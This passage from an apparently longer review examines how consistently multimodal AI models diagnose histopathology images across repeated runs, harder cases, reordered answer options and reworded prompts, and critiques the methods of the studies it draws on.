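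### Other tissues, and results that nobody reported

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Reproducibility of ChatGPT-4o for HER2 Immunohistochemistry Scoring* (Charoenlap, Arunsawat and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a different kind of stain. Immunohistochemistry uses antibodies to show where a protein is, in this case HER2, which some breast cancers produce in excess. Pathologists score the stain from 0 to 3+, and a score of 2+ is equivocal and leads to a genetic test. The researchers gave GPT-4o five images of each of 81 cases that pathologists had scored 2+, in three separate sessions.

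The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for GPT-4o's scores across three sessions was 0.78. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases, so 1 would mean the sessions agreed perfectly. However, GPT-4o missed 14 of the 20 HER2-positive cancers to which it gave a clear score. It gave 10 of those 14 the same low score, 1+, in all three sessions, so asking again would not have exposed those errors.

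In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enabled Multimodal Large Language Model for Histopathologic Grading*, Mijares, Gan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 three times on each of 127 skin cases at a temperature of 0.1. They repeated the runs because they expected the answers to vary, but they published only the majority grade, so there is no agreement figure for skin. A count of how often the three grades matched would have been one of the few measurements of a recent model's consistency at a low temperature.

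Some reliability figures in this literature measure agreement between graders, not between repeat runs of a model. Mavrych, Yousef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual recognition limitations in multimodal large language models*, report intraclass correlation coefficients of 0.945 to 0.989 for how closely three professors agreed when grading four models' answers about images of normal tissue. The models answered each question only once.

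The table brings together the histology results. In one of the studies, *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma to sort patches of colon tissue into nine types. The discussion of temperature 0 below covers this study in more detail.

| Study | Task | Model | Runs | Settings | Agreement | Accuracy |
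|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Colon polyps, 3 types | GPT-4 | 2, six months apart | Not stated | 47% same, kappa 0.20 | 40%, then 47% |
| *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* | Breast, malignant or benign | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | Web defaults | 97% all same, kappa 0.97 | 99% |
| | | ChatGPT 5.3 | 5 | Web defaults | Kappa 0.77 | 84% |
| | | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | Web defaults | 14% all same, kappa 0.01 | 55% (majority) |
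| | | Grok 4.2 | 5 | Web defaults | Kappa −0.03, nearly always "malignant" | 47–48% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mouth and jaw, open question | GPT-4o | 2 | Temperature 1 | 58% same | 19% |
| | | o3 | 2 | Temperature 1 | 40% same | 32% |
| Charoenlap and colleagues | Breast, HER2 score | GPT-4o | 3 | Not stated | ICC 0.78 | 79% (equivocal scores left out) |
| Sinhal and colleagues | Colon tissue, 9 types | MedGemma 27B | 2 | Temperature 0 | 97% and 100% same | 41% and 35% |
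| Mijares and colleagues | Skin cancer grade; mole grade | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | Temperature 0.1 | Not reported | 90%; 45% (majority) |

No one appears to have published a repeat-run study of Gleason grading, the standard way to grade prostate cancer, and the table includes no kidney biopsies either. Yurdem and colleagues also repeated prompts on tissue images at a range of temperatures, but they compared logits instead of diagnoses.

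Exact repeatability in histology therefore ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance, depending on the model and the task. The rows in the table differ too much to show whether the model or the task matters more. All of these studies used selected images or patches, so none measures the variation when software picks a new random set of patches from a whole slide. MedGemma is the only model in the table with medical training, and none was built specifically for pathology.

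### Comparisons from outside histology

Two studies of images outside histopathology give some idea of how newer or more widely used models behave on difficult questions. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave five models 50 hard X-ray, CT and MRI cases three times each in August 2025. Experts scored each diagnosis 1 if it was right, 0.5 if partly right and 0 if wrong. The mean kappa between runs was 0.64 for GPT-5, 0.61 for o3, 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.41 for Grok-4 and −0.01 for Claude Opus 4.1.

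These kappas compare scores, so they measure whether a model was right on the same cases each time. Two different wrong diagnoses both score 0 and count as agreement. This matters most for Claude Opus 4.1, whose accuracy was 1%, or about one and a half points over 150 answers. Nearly all its scores were 0 and therefore matched, but its kappa was close to zero because the few points it earned did not recur on the same cases. The kappa doesn't show whether its wrong diagnoses changed between runs or stayed the same. GPT-5's kappa is easier to interpret because the model had an accuracy of 30% and solved a fairly stable set of cases.

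Lau and colleagues ran VIALS, a test of scientific images, on models from 2026 such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The best score for solving a task at least once in three attempts (pass@3) was more than 20 percentage points above the best score for solving it all three times (pass^3). If one model achieved both scores, it solved more than a fifth of the tasks on some attempts but not others. The gap may be a different size for tissue images.

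### Why answers can change at temperature 0

At temperature 0, identical logits lead to identical answers, but on real systems the logits can differ slightly between runs.

The first cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many AI models use, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals at a higher precision, so the real discrepancies are much smaller, but a model performs billions of additions for each token.

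The order of those additions can depend on batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. A company that hosts a model batches requests from many users, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software may divide up the arithmetic differently for different batch sizes, so the same image and prompt can produce slightly different logits at different times.

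These differences usually have no effect. If "muscle" has a logit of 12 and "stroma" (connective tissue) has 10, a change in the fourth decimal place still leaves "muscle" with the higher logit. But if the two logits are 12.0001 and 12.0000, the same change can reverse their order. Once one token differs, all the later ones may differ too.

A company can also change the model, or the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt, and keep the same product name. Datta and colleagues warn that chat websites may change their sampling settings or show different versions to different users as an experiment. A user who sees a new answer usually cannot tell which of these happened.

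In the summer of 2026, Sinhal and colleagues ran MedGemma through a server at the University of Florida, using one prompt at temperature 0 on two large collections of colon patches. They then ran the same prompt again on 1,800 patches from each collection. The label changed for 54 of the 1,800 patches in the first collection and for none in the second.

Rounding errors occurring at a constant rate could not plausibly produce both results. At the average rate over the two collections, 1.5%, the chance of no changes in 1,800 independent patches is about one in 650 billion. Sinhal and colleagues conclude that the conditions on the server must have differed between the runs. They could not find out how, because the server did not show which version of the model it was using.

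A third run in October differed from the original on 30 patches in the first collection and 17 in the second. The researchers extracted the labels by a slightly different rule, so the counts are not exactly comparable. Still, the first collection had no more changed labels after three months than it had within the summer, which suggests that the model was not drifting steadily away from its original answers. Repeats close together were stable, at least on a trivial input. The researchers sent a plain grey square ten times with each of five prompts, all within about two minutes, and each prompt got the same answer every time.

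Temperature 0 made MedGemma's answers highly repeatable but did not guarantee identical ones. Between sessions, no labels changed in one collection and at most 3% changed in the other.

### How far to trust a score from a single run

Most published accuracy figures come from one run. On a large test, this is less of a problem than the repeat studies might suggest, because changes in individual answers tend to cancel out. When 54 of MedGemma's labels changed, its estimated accuracy on the whole collection fell only from 40.2% to 40.1%.

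Chance has much more influence on a small test. If Claude Haiku behaved like a weighted coin on the 58 breast images, its accuracy would typically differ by about 7 percentage points between two runs. On 10,000 images, the difference would be about half a point. The usual confidence interval for an accuracy score treats each answer as a random draw, so it already allows for this variation, provided the answers vary independently. A five-point lead for one model over another on 58 images is therefore weak evidence that it is more accurate, whether or not the researchers repeated the test.

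Scores based on a majority vote need more caution, since a user who asks once doesn't benefit from the vote. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compares first answers with majority votes on 94 ultrasound cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 48.9% right with its first answer and 55.3% with the majority of ten. Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant change, with 74.5% on the first answer and 73.4% by majority. Mijares and colleagues' 90% for skin cancer grading is based on a majority vote over three runs, so a single run might do worse, and their paper gives no way to estimate by how much.

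Finally, a score applies only to the version that the researchers tested. GPT-4 recognised 9 out of 20 tubular adenomas in January 2024 and 14 out of 20 in July, under the same product name.

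## Do answers become less stable as questions get harder?

Answers probably do become less stable as questions get harder, but the evidence is indirect. The repeat tests on breast, mouth and colon images used different models, questions and tissues, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Two studies from 2026 provide more direct evidence. Yurdem and colleagues repeated three prompts of increasing complexity many times each, but compared logits rather than checking whether the diagnosis changed. In *CaseScope*, Zhang and colleagues compared diagnoses on cases with close alternatives, but changed the order of the options between runs, so they never repeated an identical question.

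### Three kinds of difficulty

A question about tissue can be hard because it asks for a lot. Giving the diagnosis, the grade and the percentage of the tissue that is tumour takes more than describing the cells. A question can also be hard because the possible diagnoses look alike. A fibroadenoma of the breast is benign and a phyllodes tumour can be malignant, but both are mixtures of glands and connective tissue, and they can look similar in a small biopsy. In other cases, the slide may not show the answer. Pathologists define one type of kidney cancer by a rearranged gene, which an H&E stain does not show.

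A more demanding request usually needs a longer answer with more separate findings, so two runs have more chances to differ even if the model's confidence in each finding is the same.

When the possible diagnoses look alike, the gap between the top logits shrinks. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 1 and 0, two draws agreed 95% of the time. If the second diagnosis also had a logit of 5, two draws would agree only 50% of the time. Greedy decoding hides such a tie because it keeps returning the same diagnosis until a change as small as reordering the options switches the answer.

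Ambiguous tissue can produce the same tie, but in this case a better model would not remove it. If the tissue fits two diagnoses equally well, a well-calibrated model should give each a probability of about 50%, so two sampled answers will disagree about half the time.

A model can get a hard question wrong in the same way every time, as GPT-4o did with most of the HER2-positive cancers it missed. Low accuracy on hard questions therefore does not by itself show that answers are unstable.

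### A more demanding request

In a study published in March 2026, Yurdem and colleagues tested VILA-M3, LLaVA-Med v1.5 and PRISM on 100 patches from ARCH, a collection of images from pathology textbooks and articles. They used three prompts of increasing difficulty. The basic prompt asked about the appearance of the cells, the intermediate one asked for a diagnosis with a grade, and the advanced one asked for a systematic quantitative analysis. Each model answered every prompt 30 times per patch at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 99,000 answers per model. The researchers then compared the logits from every pair of runs. The table shows their average cosine similarity over all temperatures, where higher values mean more consistent logits.

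| Model | Cell appearance | Diagnosis and grade | Quantitative analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-M3 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| PRISM | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Similarity falls at each step for VILA-M3 and LLaVA-Med and hardly changes for PRISM. The experiment does not fully support the researchers' conclusions that complex diagnostic prompts make the first two models less certain and that PRISM, the pathology-specific model, is robust.

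The prompts probably called for answers of different lengths, and length alone lowers the score. For a given image and prompt, the logits are the same in every run until two runs pick different tokens. After that, the model is continuing two different texts. If two runs have a 99% chance of picking the same token at each step, they will match throughout a 20-token answer 82% of the time, but throughout a 200-token answer only 13% of the time.

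The same assumption gives the average share of positions at which the two runs still have identical logits. For an answer of L tokens, it is

(1 − 0.99ᴸ) / (0.01 × L)

This is 91% for 20 tokens and 43% for 200, although the model's per-token confidence is the same in both cases. Yurdem and colleagues do not report how long the answers were, so a reader cannot tell how much of the fall comes from length.

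Using one prompt per level also makes it impossible to separate the difficulty of a prompt from its wording. A hundred patches and 30 repeats make each average precise, but they don't solve this problem. Wording can have a sizeable effect, as Zhang and colleagues found in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* when they rephrased questions about slides. Several prompts at each level would have shown whether the levels differ from each other more than prompts within the same level do.

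The researchers also did not score any of the answers, so the study cannot show that the basic prompt was easy for the models. Results from CaseScope suggest it may not have been. In one task, LLaVA-Med v1.5 judged whether statements about the tissue's appearance were true. Half were false, and it judged 49.7% correctly, the same as guessing. That task is harder than a free description, because the false statements describe similar diseases and the model was given several images tiled into one. Even so, its consistent answers about cell appearance may be stock descriptions that would fit many tissues.

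### Problems with the comparison between models

PRISM's flat scores are probably a product of the method. According to Yurdem and colleagues, PRISM's generation process has no temperature scaling, so its randomness must come from another source, such as added noise. For all three prompts, the average difference between two runs' rescaled logits rises by exactly 0.1 for each 0.1 of temperature. Noise that grows in proportion to the temperature would produce this straight line whatever the question was. For the other two models, the relationship is curved and differs from prompt to prompt.

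The study's comparison has no truly general-purpose model, because VILA-M3, which it presents as one, was given extra medical training. The models also differ in size, with 8 billion parameters in VILA-M3, 7 billion in LLaVA-Med and 0.6 billion in PRISM. Even if PRISM were more stable under ordinary sampling, its pathology training would be only one possible reason.

The researchers rescaled every measure within each model, so the scores can't be compared across models, although the researchers say they can. In the detailed results for each temperature, every model's highest cosine similarity is 1 and its lowest is 0. On that scale, a model whose real similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.99 would look the same as one whose similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.10.

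The detailed results also contradict the averages in the table above. At temperature 1, PRISM's similarity for the three prompts is 0.03, 0.04 and 0.00 in the detailed results, but above 0.9 in the paper's text. PRISM's detailed figures average about 0.77 for each prompt, compared with the published averages of 0.90 to 0.93. The rescaling may explain these differences, but the paper describes both sets of figures as normalised in the same way.

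Yurdem and colleagues report that LLaVA-Med's Jensen–Shannon divergence was 17.8 times higher for the diagnosis prompt than for the basic one (0.321 compared with 0.018). But the paper's detailed figures average about 0.74 and 0.50, a ratio of 1.5, so one of the main findings for LLaVA-Med depends on which figures are right. The paper also recommends temperatures up to 0.5 for LLaVA-Med's basic prompt to keep similarity above 0.90, but the detailed figure at 0.5 is 0.56.

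In both sets of figures, VILA-M3 and LLaVA-Med were most consistent on the basic prompt, about cell appearance. At temperature 0.3, for example, LLaVA-Med's detailed scores are 0.84 for that prompt and 0.46 for each of the others. The evidence for a further fall in similarity from diagnosis to quantitative analysis is much weaker. VILA-M3's detailed scores average 0.56 for cell appearance, 0.40 for diagnosis and 0.39 for quantitative analysis, so nearly all of its decline comes between the first two prompts.

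### Grades and percentages in written reports

Models have particular trouble with quantities. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes REG 2025, a competition to build models that write short structured reports from whole-slide images. The organisers collected 10,494 pairs of slides and reports from five hospitals, covering seven organs, and 24 teams submitted results.

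On one prostate biopsy, models did worse as the report required more detail. Cancer made up 5% of the tissue. Of the ten models in this example, four reported no tumour. Three found the cancer but gave the wrong Gleason score. The other three found the cancer and gave the right Gleason score, but put the tumour volume at 15%, 50% and 90%. Those three reports still scored about 0.975 out of 1, because the competition's scoring depended on shared wording, keywords and embeddings, which a single wrong number hardly affects.

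The instability Lee and colleagues describe is disagreement among different teams' models, and between those models and the reference report, on one slide. Any one model might still have given the same wrong percentage every time. The organisers also chose this slide to illustrate the problem, so its error rates are not typical of the whole test.

Measuring the repeatability of a percentage also means deciding which differences matter. Part of the standard grade for breast cancer depends on how much of the tumour forms tubules: more than 75% scores 1, 10 to 75% scores 2, and less than 10% scores 3. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 40, 50 or 60%. Two runs give the same number only a third of the time, but the score is always 2. If the model is equally likely to write 70, 75 or 80%, the numbers match just as often, but the scores differ 44% of the time. The estimates are equally spread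 out in both cases, so the second tumour is harder to grade consistently only because it lies near a cut-off. Lee and colleagues found errors in the scores for tubules and cell division, but they did not repeat the runs, so how often these scores change is unknown.

### Diagnoses that look alike

CaseScope, published in November 2026, tests whether models can distinguish a diagnosis from close alternatives. Its main set has 436 cases from a teaching library for trainee pathologists. Each case has several H&E images of one lesion, usually about five, from low to high magnification. The model receives the images, usually with the site of the specimen, and chooses one of ten diagnoses. The wrong options come from a structured list of diseases, with priority for known look-alikes and diseases in the same family. The ten options for one skin question include melanoma, a freckle, a keloid scar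 and several kinds of mole.

Zhang and colleagues asked each question ten times, once for each rotation of the answer options, a method called circular evaluation. They tested 28 open models and four proprietary ones. The open models used greedy decoding, so changes in their answers come almost entirely from the order of the options. The image library is private, and a search of 228,899 public pathology images found no near-duplicates. Memorised answers are therefore less of a concern than with the breast images that Gemini classified almost perfectly.

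The team repeated the test on 800 cases from published atlases. The table shows the results for both sets as percentages. "Accuracy" is the average over the ten runs, "all right" is the share of cases with ten correct answers, and "all same" is the share with ten identical diagnoses, right or wrong.

| Model | Teaching: accuracy | All right | All same | Atlas: accuracy | All right | All same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
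| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.3 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 49.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 67.4 | 49.3 | 58.7 | 57.1 | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.0 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 29.9 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 57.3 | 31.9 | 40.4 | 46.6 | 24.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.6 | 17.9 | 21.6 | 41.7 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 41.2 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 29.5 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Patho-R1-7B | 36.2 | 7.1 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 7.6 | 14.8 |
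| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.2 | 10.6 | 21.8 | 30.3 | 12.1 | 21.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 21.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model overall, gave the same diagnosis across all ten rotations on 67% of the teaching cases. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate open model, did so on only 22%. Qwen's diagnosis was correct about half the time on a single run, but it was correct on every run for fewer than a fifth of the cases.

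These drops are large, but they would be much larger if errors fell on cases at random. If Qwen3.5-9B had a 50.6% chance of being right on every run of every case, it would get all ten rotations right on 0.1% of cases (0.506¹⁰), but it did so on 17.9%. For Sonnet, the same calculation gives 8.7%, and the actual figure is 61.7%. Errors therefore cluster in particular cases, and each model gets some cases right whatever the order.

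Excluding the cases each model always got right, average accuracy was about 40% for Qwen3.5-9B and 43% for Sonnet, compared with 10% for guessing. On the remaining cases, the models often chose the correct diagnosis but switched to a wrong one when the options were reordered, as would be expected if diagnoses were nearly tied.

Some of the instability has little to do with difficulty. LLaVA-Med chose option A in 54% of its answers to the teaching cases and MedGemma in 33%, although each letter was correct equally often. A model with such a strong preference will change its diagnosis when the options are reordered, on easy and hard cases alike. The proprietary models showed almost no preference, choosing no letter in more than 12% of their answers.

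Among the open models, stability does not follow accuracy closely. Qwen3-VL-8B was 20 percentage points less accurate than Qwen3.5-9B on the teaching cases, but kept its diagnosis just as often. Patho-R1-7B, a pathology model, was the best open model at naming a disease without answer options, yet it kept the same choice on only 12% of the cases.

### Are the harder cases the unstable ones?

The two sets of cases allow a rough test. The atlas cases were harder for all four proprietary models, whose accuracy was 8 to 11 points lower than on the teaching cases. The share of cases on which they never changed their diagnosis was also 8 to 10 points lower. Qwen3-VL-8B was about as accurate on one set as on the other, and its stability was almost the same on both. Patho-R1-7B was an exception, as it was less accurate on the atlas cases but slightly more stable.

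A different mix of diseases explains at most part of the drop. On the 347 diseases that appear in both sets, the proprietary models' all-right score was 13 points lower for the atlas cases. But the atlas cases also had fewer images, the printed figures may have reproduced the tissue differently, and the wrong options came from a larger list. Any of these differences could affect stability without making the diagnosis itself harder.

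Zhang and colleagues also made the same cases harder by removing the specimen site from the prompt, while keeping the images and options unchanged. The all-right score fell for 25 of the 28 open models. The largest drop was 9.4 points, from 12.6% to 3.2%, for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. This comparison avoids the differences between the two sets, but a lower score could mean that a model became less accurate, less stable or both, and the published results for this experiment do not separate these effects.

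The open models were less accurate when more of the wrong options were closely related to the correct disease. On a single run, they were right on 34% of questions that had no wrong option from the correct disease's family, and on 25% of those that had five or more. Closeness may not explain the whole difference, because diseases with many relatives may be harder to recognise whatever the other options are. To isolate its effect, a tester could ask about each case twice, once with similar alternatives and once with very different ones.

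When the models were wrong, they also chose look-alike diagnoses more often than chance would predict. On the 178 teaching cases with a classic look-alike among the options, look-alikes made up 26.6% of the open models' wrong answers, compared with 14.7% if errors had been spread evenly over the wrong options. For the proprietary models, the share was 33 to 45%. The stronger models made fewer mistakes, and a larger share of their mistakes were ones a trainee might also make.

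Zhang and colleagues do not report stability by question difficulty. They break down accuracy by how similar the options are, but they give the share of unchanged diagnoses only for each set as a whole. The low accuracy on questions with many similar options could come from answers that change with every rotation, or from a model choosing the same look-alike ten times. Changing answers seem likely to account for much of it, because the open models so rarely kept any diagnosis, but CaseScope does not demonstrate this.

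### Sorting, grading and naming

CaseScope includes other tasks on the same images. In triage, the model sorts a lesion into one of four groups: not a tumour, benign, malignant, or an intermediate group that includes borderline tumours and cancers that have not yet spread. In grading, it chooses among two to four grades. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was correct in every rotation on 61.7% of diagnosis questions, 75.5% of triage questions and 79.5% of grading questions. The best open models reached 17.9%, 34.5% and 36.4%.

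These results don't show that diagnosis is the least stable task, because a diagnosis question has ten rotations, while a triage question has four and a grading question has as few as two. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each run would score 35% with ten rotations, 66% with four and 81% with two. A fair comparison would use the same number of runs for each task. The grading results are also imprecise because they come from only 44 questions.

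The proprietary models put 10 to 34% of malignant or in situ cases in one of the two harmless groups, an error that would be dangerous in practice. The open models' rates ranged from 3 to 52%. Qwen2-VL-7B had the lowest rate, but only because it labelled 90% of the harmless lesions as malignant or borderline. Such a model might give very stable answers, for the same reason that Grok 4.2 gave five identical answers for most breast images.

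Naming a disease without options is harder than choosing from a list. Sonnet named the exact disease in 60.6% of the teaching cases, compared with 78.3% accuracy when it had ten options. For GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 39.9% and 67.4%. On the 453 less familiar diseases that appear only in the atlases, the proprietary models' naming score was 11.4 points lower than on the shared diseases, while their all-right score for choosing was 4 points higher. The models could apparently recognise many of these diseases in a list but not name them unaided. The team asked for each open diagnosis only once, so it has no stability figures for the task closest to what a pathologist does.

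### How trainees and pathologists did on the same cases

Eight doctors answered 120 of the teaching cases. Two were in each of the three years of residency (specialist training), and two were attending pathologists, who had finished training. They wrote a diagnosis for each case before seeing the ten options. The table gives each pair's average score and the models' single-run scores on the same cases, in per cent.

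| | Named the exact disease | Chose correctly from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Attending pathologists | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| Third-year residents | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| Second-year residents | 52.5 | 68.8 |
| First-year residents | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 42.5 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39.2 | 62.5 |
| Patho-R1-7B | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.5 | 53.3 |

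Sonnet performed like a third-year resident on both tasks. GPT-5.6-sol came close to that level when it could choose from a list, but was nearer to the first-year residents when it had to name the disease. With 120 cases, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 6 to 9 points either way. Two doctors per group also cannot represent everyone at that stage of training.

This comparison covers accuracy on a single attempt. The doctors saw each case once, with the options in one order, so the study cannot show whether they would have kept their diagnoses more often than Sonnet did. Unlike in normal practice, they worked from selected images and could not consult reference works or colleagues.

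### Tissue that does not settle the question

Zhang and colleagues rated each disease by whether an H&E stain is normally enough to diagnose it. Of the 436 teaching cases, 194 had a disease that the stain alone can establish, 221 had one that it suggests but other tests usually confirm, and 21 had one that requires another test. Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy on these groups was 83.9%, 74.6% and 66.2%. All but one of the open models also did better when the stain was sufficient than when it was only suggestive, with averages of 33.0% and 25.8%.

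Like the results for similar options, these figures measure accuracy, and the team did not publish stability for the three groups. The rating also applies to the disease rather than to the images in a particular case, so a textbook example of a disease that usually needs more tests may be easy to recognise, and a poor sample of a common cancer may be impossible to diagnose.

CaseScope's rules also keep two diseases out of the same question if H&E staining cannot distinguish them. An example is atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth in the milk ducts of the breast, and low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the ducts. This is sensible for a test that needs one correct answer, but it removes the cases where an unstable diagnosis would be least surprising.

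Similarly, the organisers of REG 2025 excluded slides that expert reviewers found equivocal, such as stomach biopsies on the border between severe dysplasia and cancer, because pathologists disagree about such cases. Removing these and poor-quality slides made the collection 15.4% smaller. A laboratory cannot exclude its borderline cases, so a model may be less stable in routine use than on either test.

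Some uncertain cases remained in the competition, and the models often gave them definite diagnoses. When the reference report gave only a broad category covering both fibroadenoma and phyllodes tumour, models frequently named one or the other. They changed "non-small cell carcinoma, favor adenosquamous carcinoma" to a firm diagnosis of a different subtype, and they commonly reported atypical ductal hyperplasia as carcinoma in situ.

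Stability is harder to judge when the tissue fits two diagnoses, because the correct report then describes the uncertainty and may recommend further testing. A model that reported the uncertainty every time would be stable and correct, while a model that always named the same one of the two diagnoses would be just as stable but would hide the uncertainty. If its answer alternated between the two, repeated runs would at least show that the case needed a closer look. A benchmark that accepts only definite diagnoses gives no credit for correctly reporting the uncertainty.

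A study from outside pathology supports the idea that answers change most in borderline cases. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) repeated identical requests for a yes-or-no verdict. Over five runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy averaged 73%, and its best and worst runs differed by 7 percentage points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verdict changed between runs for 16% to 37% of the 43 video clips, depending on the set-up. The paper attributes the changes to borderline verdicts.

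The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer on only 3% of the breast images. Both tasks had two possible answers, so the number of options cannot explain the difference. But one task used video and the other used single images, the prompts were different, and the model may have seen the breast images in training. The comparison shows that a model can be very stable on one task and unstable on another, but not how Gemini 3.1 Pro would behave on borderline tissue.

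## Do answers depend on the wording of the question and on the tissue?

A model's diagnosis should stay the same when the question is reworded and change when the tissue changes in a diagnostically relevant way. Repeating an identical question tests neither requirement, and rotating the answer options, as in CaseScope, changes only their order.

Some rewordings change the meaning of the question. "Which cancer is this?" assumes that cancer is present, while "Is there cancer?" does not, so a model may reasonably answer them differently. A fair test changes only the wording, for example by replacing "invasive ductal carcinoma" with "infiltrating ductal carcinoma".

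Generative models answer a question about the image, whereas contrastive classifiers match the image to a list of descriptions. The effect of wording on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence of its effect on the other.

### Rewording questions for generative models

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang and colleagues reworded multiple-choice questions by paraphrasing the question, changing the sentence that introduced it, or adding a line that gave the model a persona. They gave these versions to SlideChat, the general-purpose models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and the text-only model Qwen3.

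Paraphrasing the question changed 8 to 23% of the answers but had no measurable effect on accuracy. A hypothetical example with eight kidney tumours shows how answers can change without affecting accuracy.

| Slide | Correct diagnosis | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear cell | Clear cell | Clear cell |
| 2 | Clear cell | Clear cell | Clear cell |
| 3 | Clear cell | Clear cell | **Papillary** |
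| 4 | Papillary | Papillary | Papillary |
| 5 | Papillary | Clear cell | **Papillary** |
| 6 | Papillary | Clear cell | **Chromophobe** |
| 7 | Chromophobe | Chromophobe | Chromophobe |
| 8 | Chromophobe | Clear cell | Clear cell |

The model gets five of the eight slides right with either wording, so its accuracy is 62.5% both times. But three diagnoses changed, which is a flip rate of 37.5%. If a answers go from right to wrong, b go from wrong to right and c go from one wrong diagnosis to another, then for n questions

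change in accuracy = (b − a) / n

flip rate = (a + b + c) / n

In the example, a, b and c are all 1. The gain on slide 5 cancels the loss on slide 3, and slide 6 does not affect accuracy.

When Zhang and colleagues combined paraphrases with new framing, 25% of answers changed. SlideChat was the most stable of the four models, but it still changed a quarter of its answers when only the framing sentence varied. Accuracy changed measurably only when a persona line was added for Qwen3-VL. The paper does not report how often answers changed when the question stayed the same, or whether the models sampled their answers at random, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with wording.

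A flip rate also depends on which rewordings the researchers choose. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) compared several kinds of rewording on yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6 to 8% of answers. Restructuring the sentence changed 10 to 15%. Turning "Is there X?" into a question such as "Can X be identified?" changed 25 to 35%, though this arguably shifts the meaning slightly, from whether X is present to whether it is visible.

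The order in which a prompt lists the possible diagnoses can matter even more. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether each of 90 patients had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, or a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere. Pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis from tissue, but the models received only MRI scans, so the results are not direct evidence about histopathology.

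All the models ran at temperature 0 and could also answer "unsure". When the researchers named metastasis before glioblastoma, MedGemma 27B changed its answer for 59% of patients on one type of scan and 68% on the other. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B changed their answers for 6 to 17% of patients. Rephrasing the prompt changed 19% and 28% of MedGemma's answers and 3 to 11% of the other models' answers. Answers to a question that asks whether tissue is "malignant or benign" could change in the same way.

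### Rewording descriptions for contrastive classifiers

Suppose a contrastive classifier gives a lymph node slide a similarity of 0.31 to the description of a normal node and 0.30 to the description of a metastasis. If rewording the metastasis description raises its similarity to 0.32, the diagnosis changes from normal to metastasis. The new wording may also raise the similarity for most other slides, so many diagnoses can change in the same direction. The newly correct diagnoses then don't offset the newly wrong ones, and accuracy changes too.

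*PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine contrastive models on five public slide collections. The tasks were to detect metastases in lymph nodes (399 slides), judge their extent (499), grade prostate cancer (10,609), tell glioblastoma from lower-grade brain tumours (1,335) and classify colon tissue and polyps (237). Each diagnosis had five paraphrases, such as "Nodal metastatic carcinoma" and "Lymph node with metastatic carcinoma", and four versions that differed in length and style, from a keyword such as "Metastasis" to a full clinical description. Six pathologists helped write and check these descriptions.

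The table gives the percentage of slides that received the same diagnosis every time. The first figure in each cell is for the five paraphrases and the second is for the four lengths and styles.

| Model | Lymph node, metastasis or not | Lymph node, 4 levels of extent | Prostate, 6 grades | Brain, 2 types | Colon, 6 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 78 / 93 | 0 / 0 | 48 / 27 | 8 / 12 | 12 / 0 |
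| MUSK | 38 / 32 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 17 | 2 / 12 | 44 / 48 |
| CONCH | 72 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 37 | 2 / 0 |
| PathGen-CLIP | 11 / 97 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 7 | 29 / 21 | 17 / 6 |
| Patho-CLIP | 1 / 2 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 14 | 25 / 10 | 6 / 32 |
| MI-Zero | 0 / 3 | 34 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 0 |
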